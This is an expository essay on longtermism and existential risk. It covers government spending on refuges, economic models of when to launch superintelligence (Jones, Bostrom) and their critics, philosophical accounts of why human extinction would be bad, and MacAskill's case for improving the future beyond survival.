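Shulman and Thornley think governments could still pay for refuges without adopting longtermism, because cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. This has precedents in the United States. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. A court also rejected a measure of environmental damage that left out the value people place on wilderness they may never visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year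 to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

The amount depends on how many people share the concern. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But agreeing with a survey statement is easier than paying a tax, and the respondents who changed their answers may not have changed their priorities for long.

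### What a government could demand of the living

Shulman and Thornley worry that the longtermist argument justifies too much, a problem they call overshooting. Suppose 10<sup>14</sup> people might live in the future and a programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. It would save 100 million lives in expectation, worth $700 trillion at $7 million each, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists never to make this kind of calculation, which combines longtermist benefits with the price governments pay to save present lives. However, anyone who thinks the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad must be willing to pay a great deal for very small reductions in risk.

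Shulman and Thornley list things that a government committed to strong longtermism might do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a slight existential risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents never have contact with the rest of the world. To pay for all this, it might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures. Voters would soon remove a government that did these things, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

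They argue that longtermists would lose little by doing so, because the cheapest ways of reducing existential risk already pass the ordinary test, and further measures achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other lowers it by only another 0.25.

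This explains why later measures reduce risk by less, but not why a longtermist should regard those measures as unimportant. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points still saves 250 billion lives in expectation. Strong longtermists therefore need a different reason to accept the compromise. Shulman and Thornley cite both respect for other citizens and the fact that voters would reject anything more demanding.

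Ord replied that longtermism doesn't have to overshoot. Someone can believe that people matter equally wherever they live and still deny that a government may force its citizens to make unlimited sacrifices for foreigners. A longtermist can likewise believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what the present generation must give up. Longtermists may also ask for less because they are unsure of their moral views, object to coercion, or take into account what voters will accept. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that the world spent less than a thousandth of one per cent of its output on existential risk. He proposed raising this at least a hundredfold, until humanity spent more on protecting its future than on ice cream, and gave 1% as a possible long-term target.

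Shulman and Thornley answered that they had meant only the argument from the enormous number of possible future people. They agreed that other longtermist arguments do not overshoot, but doubted that a government could use them to set a budget, because the arguments include no figure for how much an intervention must reduce risk for each $1 billion it costs. They also thought Ord's 1% was a good target. When Ord compared that target with their package, he had treated the package's $400 billion as one year's spending, although it was meant to cover ten years. The package would therefore cost less than 0.2% of American GDP a year.

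Ord is right that a longtermist can consistently limit what people must sacrifice. How much to spend then depends largely on that limit and less on the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill would find this defence harder to use, because they argue that ordinary moral limits and permissions matter less when the stakes are very high.

### How much danger to accept for economic growth

The only cost of safety discussed so far is money. But some technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe could also make people alive today richer or healthier, which gives those people a reason to accept some danger. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He summarised his results in slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025). In his thought experiment, AI raises economic growth from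 its usual 2% a year to 10%, but has a one-time chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2, a second tenfold increase adds only a tenth as much as the first, and when γ is 3, it adds only a hundredth as much. Since people lose everything if they die, those with a high γ have little reason to risk their lives for more consumption.

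| What AI provides if it goes well | γ | Largest acceptable chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 1 | 33% |
| 10% growth | 2 or 3 | 2% or less |
| 10% growth, and death rates fall by half | 3 | 25% |

Jones explains the low figures by saying that people who are already comfortable gain little from more consumption, such as a fourth flat-screen television. They would rather have more years to enjoy what they have, so they would take much larger risks if AI might cure cancer and heart disease. If halving death rates increased someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, and she cared only about her expected number of years, she would accept any risk below 50%.

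Jones reasons that each person dies either of cancer or because of AI, and that only the total risk matters. The total is all that matters to a person who cares only about her own survival, or to a government that adds up the deaths of present people. A longtermist would disagree, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, while deaths from cancer do not.

Jones's thought experiment offers only a choice between developing AI and abandoning it, but a society could also wait until AI was safer. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's model to include pauses and progress in safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his results on pausing. With his corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

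### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how much risk people should accept for a much longer life. He asks when to launch an AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Some writers compare such a launch to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone now alive will eventually die without such an AI.

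In his simplest case, people must launch now or never. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

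(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Even at a 90% risk, people's average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 to 140 years. But this average combines a 10% chance of 1,400 more years with a 90% chance that everyone dies immediately.

Bostrom also considers cases where life becomes better as well as longer, and cases where medicine advances much less. The table shows the risk below which launching immediately increases expected quality-adjusted life years.

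| Average years left after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the 97% figure, a year of life in the thirty-third century counts as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year. If the death rate is constant, as he assumes, an average of 40 more years is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. That is still far above what most people would call safe, but the drop shows that much of the original result comes from the last thousand years of a very long life.

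### How long to wait

Bostrom's main model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk today is *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls continuously at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards. Without discounting, his formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

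(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by nearly 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. Most of them would otherwise have survived the launch and lived for centuries, so the gain and loss are almost equal. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is only eight months. The next table shows how the delay changes as Bostrom adds other considerations one by one.

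| Assumptions, with risk falling by 10% a year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good afterwards | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People also averse to risk | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

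Faster progress often shortens the wait, because researchers soon make the AI safe enough to launch. Very slow progress can shorten it too, because waiting then does little to reduce the risk. But with discounting and a high initial risk, slow progress leads to very long waits. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the delay in the second row of the table would be 29 years.

The model overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. An average of 40 years left implies a death rate of 2.5% a year only if the rate never changes. The real rate starts lower because many people are young, and it rises as they age. Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion. Using 0.8% in his formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6% and increases the delay from eight months to about 11 years. The true delay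 is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today would rise during those years.

A longtermist can reason similarly but would weigh different harms. The deaths of individuals are still bad, but they hardly affect the value of a future that might last millions of years. The main danger of waiting is that something else causes an existential catastrophe first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would end the danger. Someone who cared only about reaching the long future should then wait until the risk from AI had fallen to 0.1/(0.1 + 10.5), or about 1%.

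| What waiting costs | Yearly rate | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of present people, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Deaths of present people, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 6% | About 11 years |
| Existential catastrophes from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years |

All three rows assume that research keeps reducing the risk by 10% a year. The longtermist waits longest, but does not necessarily want to ban superintelligence permanently. If humanity faces some existential danger every century and only superintelligence could end it, never launching would also eventually lead to disaster. A longtermist might therefore prefer even a risky launch to a permanent ban, and still think that launching this decade would be reckless. Bostrom concluded in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste that delays of millions of years could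 be worthwhile if they made humanity safer.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also considers pausing after the technology exists but before people use it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, because researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach this stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, he recommends deciding after each result whether to continue the pause, instead of fixing an end date.

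The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually mean launching sooner. A longtermist would care much less about these differences, because every future generation has the same interest in humanity surviving the launch.

Bostrom warns that attempts to pause could go wrong. Developers might move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He therefore says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

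### What Bostrom leaves out, and his critics

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. In a note on the online version, he wrote that he had planned to ask which date would minimise existential risk, but left this for later work that might never get done. In the discussion below it, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, but he thought it might be part of a more plausible one and wanted to work out what it implied.

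The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for which question he chose to answer first, and fears that policymakers will use Bostrom's paper to justify a race to superintelligence. He also objects that Bostrom mostly considers how long and how well people would live, and neglects what they want. Häggström is an existing person who cares about future generations, for example, but Bostrom's calculation leaves out that concern. He suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

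Häggström also objects that a launch would lack consent. A patient can agree to risky surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. This objection doesn't depend on longtermism, because someone who cares only about people alive today might believe that a launch would be good for them on average and still deny that anyone may impose it on them.

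Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the online discussion that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that Bostrom's calculation of their lifespans accounts for neither wish. Bostrom replied that grandparents may want a later launch to protect their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need separate treatment. He answered the surgery comparison by saying that it can be useful to work out the consequences of a choice regardless of who has the right to make it.

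Another commenter argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have been terrible advice in the past, because an earlier generation that counted only itself should have risked human extinction for even a slim chance of immortality. The commenter also doubted that governments think this way. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, the commenter predicted, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, even though it need not shorten anyone's life.

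Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and often leave large debts to the next generation. Another participant pointed to falling birth rates as evidence that people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Both sides may be right, because people can care a great deal about whether humanity continues without caring equally about everyone who might ever live. Spending on climate change is also poor evidence of how much voters care about extinction, since few of them expect climate change to kill everyone.

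In Bostrom's simplest case, caring about humanity's survival lowers the risk a person should accept from launching superintelligence. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 44%. If humanity would also survive without superintelligence, that limit falls to 28% for a person who values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life, and to 7% for someone who values it ten times as much.

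## Moral reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on the number of future people

Someone can value humanity's survival without thinking about how many people would live if it survived. Billions of people will die over the next hundred years whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference between the two cases is whether other people outlive them. Many longtermists think this matters because the survivors' descendants could lead an enormous number of good lives. Other philosophers think it would matter even if additional good lives did not make the world better. *Why prevent human extinction?* groups some of their positions as "additional value views", because on these views humanity's future has value beyond the goodness of the lives in it.

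### A painless and voluntary end

Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have more children. Machines look after people as they grow old, and the last person dies about a century later. Nobody regrets the decision, suffers or dies early. If this ending is still wrong or regrettable, the reason must be something other than harm to people alive today.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, defends an account on which it would not be wrong. She is a contractualist. According to the best-known version of contractualism, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The objections must come from individuals, so nobody can add up the small complaints of millions of people or appeal to a value that affects no one. Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make human extinction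 wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause them various psychological traumas.

She argues that only the last two count. People who never exist cannot object to anything, and nobody can object to the loss of civilisation unless it makes someone's life worse. On her view, most of the ways humanity might actually end would still be wrong. A nuclear war would kill people, and someone who secretly made everyone infertile would take away a choice many people care about deeply. But nobody would have a complaint about the voluntary end.

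Some philosophers reply that contractualism does not rule out complaints from possible people. If existing can be good for a person, perhaps she has a claim to be born. That would make voluntary extinction wrong, but it also seems to imply that couples wrong someone when they decide not to have children. The reply also relies on the good lives that people would miss, as the longtermist argument does. Other accounts avoid both problems because they rest on a different kind of loss.

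### Projects that need successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died in old age. He then considers a case without violent deaths, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take fifty years to help anyone. A historian might also lose heart, even if she still had time to finish her book.

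Most people know that they and everyone they love will die, and they still find their lives worthwhile. Scheffler concludes that people's sense that their lives are worthwhile depends more on the existence of strangers not yet born than on their own survival.

His later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care about humanity's survival. People have an interest in living worthwhile lives, they love humanity, and they want what they value to last. There is also a kind of reciprocity, because the living need successors and future people need the living to leave them a habitable world. These reasons depend mostly on the attachments of people alive now. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that such reasons favour preserving what people already value over developing it further. If attachment were the only reason, each generation might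 be content for culture never to change again.

Comments published with Scheffler's lectures question his prediction. Harry Frankfurt thought that music and friendship, for example, would keep their value without future generations. Susan Wolf asked whether despair would be reasonable. Humanity will die out eventually anyway, yet few adults stop working because of what will happen in billions of years. If the distant end of humanity doesn't make today's projects pointless, it is not obvious why a near end should.

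Voluntary extinction is a problem for Scheffler's view because the last generation is happy. If its members don't need successors, their own interests give them no reason to have any. Scheffler could answer that people who valued science or music would want them to continue, so a contented last generation must have stopped valuing much of what people value now. That would be a reason to regret its decision, but would not show that the decision wronged anyone. Scheffler and Finneron-Burns can agree more closely about involuntary infertility, since the despair he predicts would be one of the psychological traumas she counts.

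### Humanity as something worth preserving

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that we have reason to keep humanity going because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. Many people would object for a similar reason if the owners of a great painting burned it, even if every owner had agreed. Frick bases humanity's value on capacities such as language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to create and appreciate art. He thinks the right response to this value is to protect humanity and help it flourish. This doesn't require as many people as possible, just as someone can value the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more Sphinxes.

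If many trillions of happy people all lived at once and humanity then died out, there could be as many happy lives as if those people had lived over millions of years. Someone who only wants there to be more happy people would then have no reason to prefer the longer history. On Frick's view there is a reason to prefer it, because humanity is worth preserving.

In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's answer works only if he means the value of individual humans. There can be more humans but not more than one humanity, so it makes little sense to say that valuing humanity does not commit anyone to having more of it. But individual humans die, so if valuing them never requires creating more, everyone could respect their value and still let humanity end.

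She thinks humanity is more like a forest than like the Sphinx. People who want to preserve a forest have to replace the trees that die, but they don't have to plant other forests. This seems to help Frick, because a forester can plant enough trees to keep the forest healthy without wanting to cover every field. It is hard to say how many trees a forest needs or how many people humanity needs, but most large populations are clearly big enough. If humanity ended voluntarily, people would therefore lose something of great value even though they had wronged nobody.

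It is harder to say exactly what they should preserve. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that leaves everyone alive but unable to reason, and so without the abilities that Frick thinks make humanity valuable. If those abilities are all that matters, however, machines with minds like ours could replace people without any loss. Ord and Bostrom both define "humanity" broadly enough to include such successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that people should bring about their own extinction if artificial beings could live much better lives with the same resources.

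Finneron-Burns prefers a definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She defends it with a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it may not matter which species makes scientific discoveries, but it can matter to us that humans do. This defence bases the value of human bodies on people's attachment to their own kind, which is closer to Scheffler's account than to the view that humanity has value regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

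### Work that humanity has not finished

The voluntary end would also leave some questions unanswered forever, such as whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it involved unfinished long-term endeavours. He regarded this as a personal preference, but Knutzen thinks it may be a reason that other people should accept too.

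Knutzen's argument depends on a distinction between two ways a project can be valuable. People can value continuing an activity that is never complete, such as making art, or they can value making progress towards a goal. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and he thinks reaching that goal, or getting closer to it, would be a great achievement. He compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners never see the finish but share the victory if their team wins.

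The goal has to be worth reaching for its own sake, since completing a worthless project has no value. Knutzen also excludes moral goals such as ending hunger. Feeding everyone may be more urgent than sending another probe into space, but he thinks it is part of how people should live if humanity continues, not a reason for humanity to continue.

Knutzen thinks scientific progress matters for more than its effect on people's welfare. If future physicists found a single theory of all physical forces, he thinks their discovery would be meaningful even if nobody's welfare changed. He also compares a long future in which culture hardly develops with a shorter one in which humanity achieves everything it can. If the average person is equally well off in both, the long future contains more welfare in total, so a total utilitarian would have to choose it, but the short one seems more meaningful.

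Knutzen raises an objection to his own view. Suppose people formed a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but nobody would ever see it or benefit from taking part. This would be pointless, and perhaps human achievements are equally pointless if they do not improve anyone's life. He replies that people who contribute to science, unlike those who form the chain, pursue something of genuine value, and that their work gives meaning to their lives. He adds that anyone who insists only welfare can matter is assuming the claim he disputes. These replies show that his view is coherent, but not that achievements have much value apart from welfare. Knutzen himself says that welfare might almost always outweigh this value.

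On this account, the voluntary end is regrettable because it comes too early. If people waited until they had completed every worthwhile project, Knutzen's reason would no longer apply. He accepts this because he doesn't claim to give the only explanation of what is bad about extinction. He thinks the loss of happy lives may be another.

### What the living owe the dead

Finneron-Burns looked for someone with a complaint among people who are alive or might live later. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, find one among the dead. They argue that causing extinction would wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. In outline, their argument is:

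1. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice that goes beyond her duty, because she reasonably thinks it will enable others to achieve a greater good.
2. If they then fail to promote that good, they wrong her.
3. Many people in the past made such sacrifices for those who would come after them.
4. Human extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.
5. Therefore people who cause human extinction wrong those who made them.

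A woman might spend her savings and ruin her health planting an orchard that will feed her village for centuries. If her grandchildren cut the trees down for no good reason, they seem to wrong her, even if they all agree to do it. Likewise, the consent of everyone alive is not enough to make voluntary extinction permissible. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard maintain that people can wrong those who came before them without making them worse off, so they do not have to claim that the dead can still suffer.

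In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2021) objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If the orchard has already fed twenty generations, it may have achieved everything the woman hoped for. The end of the village would prevent further benefits but would not undo the earlier ones. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from being brought into existence. Without this assumption, it is hard to see how creating more people would make a past sacrifice more worthwhile, but many people reject the same assumption in the longtermist argument.

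Whether extinction would wrong past people also depends on what they were trying to achieve. Many made sacrifices for their children, country or religion and may never have thought about humanity as a whole. An orchard keeper, for example, would have a complaint against grandchildren who let the village starve, but a weaker one against distant descendants who left the trees to rot because nobody wanted the fruit.

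Ord's idea of what people owe to the past is broader, and draws on Burke's idea of a partnership between the generations. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions that it could not have created alone, and it can repay the debt only by passing them on. Ord adds that humanity has wrongs to put right, which it cannot do if it no longer exists. Knutzen doubts that duties to the past explain why extinction is bad, and he rejects this last reason. He argues that injustice obliges any people who exist to make amends, but is not a reason to ensure that people exist.

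### Virtue, cosmic significance and God

In *The Precipice*, Ord also suggests judging humanity as if it were a single person. A teenager who risks her life for a moment's excitement lacks prudence, and he thinks a civilisation that spends almost nothing on its own survival has the same fault. This criticises how humanity behaves, whatever the size of the loss. It works better against a reckless arms race than against the voluntary end, which people might choose only after centuries of careful thought. It also leaves open how much caution is enough, because a prudent person's caution depends on what she could lose.

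Another of Ord's reasons is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can reason about right and wrong. If they died out, there might be nobody left to make the world better or to understand it. Humanity's voluntary end would then be a loss for the whole universe. The loss would be much smaller if intelligent life is common elsewhere. Rarity alone does not make something worth preserving, since nobody would mourn the loss of the only case of a disease. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that moral agents are valuable in themselves, which brings it close to Frick's.

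The philosopher Stefan Riedener has considered human extinction from the perspective of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas condemned suicide partly because it goes against a natural inclination to stay alive and partly because only God has the authority to decide when a life should end. Riedener argues that if humanity drove itself extinct, it would likewise fail to fulfil its God-given nature, and that doing so would be an act of hubris and a failure of love. On this view, people's obligations are above all to God.

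A Thomist can explain particularly well why voluntary extinction might be wrong even though each person's choice seems innocent. Aquinas, who was a friar, had to reconcile celibacy with the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply. He argued that the command applies to humanity as a whole, so some people can remain celibate as long as enough others have children. If everyone stops having children, humanity fails in a duty that no particular person had to fulfil. This account will persuade only those who share its religious premises.

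### A wrong to avoid and a priority to fund

Even if it is wrong to cause human extinction, preventing it may not be more urgent than relieving poverty or curing disease. It is wrong to burn down a museum, but a city does not have to spend most of its budget on fire protection. A government needs to know how much weight to give survival compared with other goals.

Suppose two programmes cost the same. One will certainly save a million people from malaria. The other lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation. Someone who counts only these lives should choose the malaria programme, which saves 200,000 more. Someone who also values humanity's survival should switch only if she considers that survival worth more than 2 billion present lives, because 0.01% of 2 billion is 200,000. If the malaria programme saved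 10 million people instead, survival would have to be worth more than 92 billion lives. A longtermist who expects 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would value survival far above both thresholds.

Frick, Knutzen, and Kaczmarek and Beard provide no figure for this calculation. Their reasons could decide a close choice, but they do not make every small reduction in extinction risk more important than saving people now. Some philosophers would refuse to assign a figure to the value of humanity's survival. They might treat it as a limit on what anyone may do, for example by forbidding research that could create an unstoppable virus. Such a limit can be very strict without determining how much to spend on finding asteroids.

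Finneron-Burns raises the related problem that humanity's good can conflict with the good of its members. If climate change threatens human survival, people may need to give up travel, meat and modern conveniences. In an extreme case, they might have to suffer so that the species can continue, and she is unsure whether the value of humanity could justify their suffering.

If humanity were ending because people chose not to have children, preventing extinction would require some people to have children they did not want, and women would bear most of the burden. Someone can therefore regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss and still deny that a government may force anyone to have children to prevent it.

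This disagreement has little effect on most current policy, because nobody expects humanity to go extinct by everyone choosing not to have children. A pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live, so Finneron-Burns has strong reasons to oppose both without giving any weight to the future of humanity.

### How far into the future these reasons reach

Several of these philosophers care about the far future for reasons that do not depend on how many people will live in it. They disagree about what has to last and for how long, so they also disagree about whether a permanent halt to progress would be a serious loss if nobody died.

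| Reason to prevent extinction | What should continue | For how long | Is permanent stagnation a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment (Scheffler) | What people now value | With no natural limit | Not if those things survive |
| Final value (Frick) | Humanity in a flourishing state | With no natural limit | Only if people stop flourishing |
| Unfinished projects (Knutzen) | Progress towards worthwhile goals | Until people reach the goals or can go no further | Yes |
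| Past sacrifices (Kaczmarek and Beard) | The good that the sacrifices made possible | As long as they can still bear fruit | Yes, if it wastes them |

Ord's broad definition of longtermism would include most of these views. Even under MacAskill's narrower definition, someone who accepted Frick's account and made humanity's survival one of her main priorities would be a longtermist. Finneron-Burns's objections to extinction don't commit her to longtermism, because they are based on the interests of the people it would harm.

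These views still differ from most forms of longtermism on which risks are worth taking. Suppose one policy guarantees that humanity will flourish for another thousand years and then die out peacefully. Another gives humanity a 1% chance of flourishing for a million years and a 99% chance that nobody has any more children, so that humanity ends with the people now alive. If the population stays the same size, the second policy produces about ten times as many future lives in expectation, so a total utilitarian should choose it. Someone who wants the things she values to outlive her, or wants science to get much further, has good reason to choose the first.

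## Longtermism that does not put existential risk first

Longtermists can focus on improving the future humanity will have if it survives, rather than on raising its chance of survival. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, making its entire future 1% better is worth as much as raising that chance to 80.8%. A longtermist might therefore prefer to improve moral values, prevent extreme suffering, save money for later or reform governments.

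### Trajectory changes

Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) describes the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Curing a child's blindness has a "proximate" benefit, because the child can see, and it may also speed up development very slightly if the child grows up to be more productive. A trajectory change alters where the graphs go, not just how soon they get there. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb only sped up development, because someone else would have invented it later. The writing of the US Constitution may have been a trajectory change, since Americans might still live under a different document if different people had written it.

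Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term only for other improvements that are morally significant and extremely long-lasting, and that would not have happened anyway. With this narrower meaning, longtermists can ask whether trajectory changes are ever a better use of effort than preventing existential catastrophes.

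Bostrom's maxipok rule implies that other ways of improving the far future should rarely take priority over reducing existential risk. Beckstead replies that the rule does not follow from the size of the future. A lasting change in values or social norms might make the future better by only a hundredth or a millionth. Preventing a catastrophe would be worth far more, but the smaller change might be much easier to bring about, though Beckstead does not claim that it is. He thinks reducing existential risk may be the most attractive option, because it works even if people know very little about the far future. Small trajectory changes are hard to plan. For example, nobody could have predicted how Jesus's life would affect later centuries. Beckstead therefore suggests broad measures, such as improving education, science and political systems.

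The two aims can also conflict. Forethought, a research organisation, gives an example in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be somewhat authoritarian, and would make civilisation 5% less valuable for the rest of its existence. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript *b* stands for doing nothing and *x* for taking the action. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

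(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

If *K<sub>b</sub>* is 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 in value by lowering the risk and subtracts 1 × 5 by making the future worse. Following maxipok would mean choosing it despite the net loss of 4.

Bostrom's possible defence is his suggestion that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad, and that many civilisations that are good enough would gradually approach the best possible path. In that case, the 5% loss would eventually disappear. Forethought answers that a permanent dictator could make the future almost anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what he wanted. Groups with different values might also divide space between them and use some of it well and some badly. These possibilities make a strict division into two groups hard to believe,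 but the example still depends on the 5% loss lasting, which Bostrom's defence denies.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring survival. The essay opens a series that he wrote partly with the philosopher Fin Moorhouse. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, sets out the underlying model, in which the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. *S* ("Surviving") is the probability that nothing this century reduces the future's value to almost zero. *F* ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

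MacAskill supposes that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, which he says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. If survival were certain, the future would be worth 1 × 0.1, a gain of 0.02. If every surviving future were as good as possible, the future would be worth 0.8 × 1, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

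The table gives the ratio for other values of *S* and *F*. Its last row adds a case that MacAskill and Trammell do not consider, in which a surviving future is likely to be nearly as good as possible.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio | Ratio if each rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
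| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 99 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The arithmetic is right, but the figure of 36 compares two complete solutions, and no donor can fund either. If a donor could raise *S* or *F* by one percentage point for the same price, raising *F* would be only 8 times as valuable. Progress on each goal also makes the other more valuable. Achieving both would add 0.92, more than the 0.74 sum of the separate gains, because survival is worth ten times as much if the future will be excellent. A longtermist who expects others to make the future much better therefore has more reason to work on survival.

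MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds at greatest risk of catastrophe are likely to have worse futures if they survive. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average risk is still 20%. But someone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in the badly run world, where survival is worth little. Making survival certain would then add only about 0.004 instead of 0.02, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185.

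### What "possible value" measures

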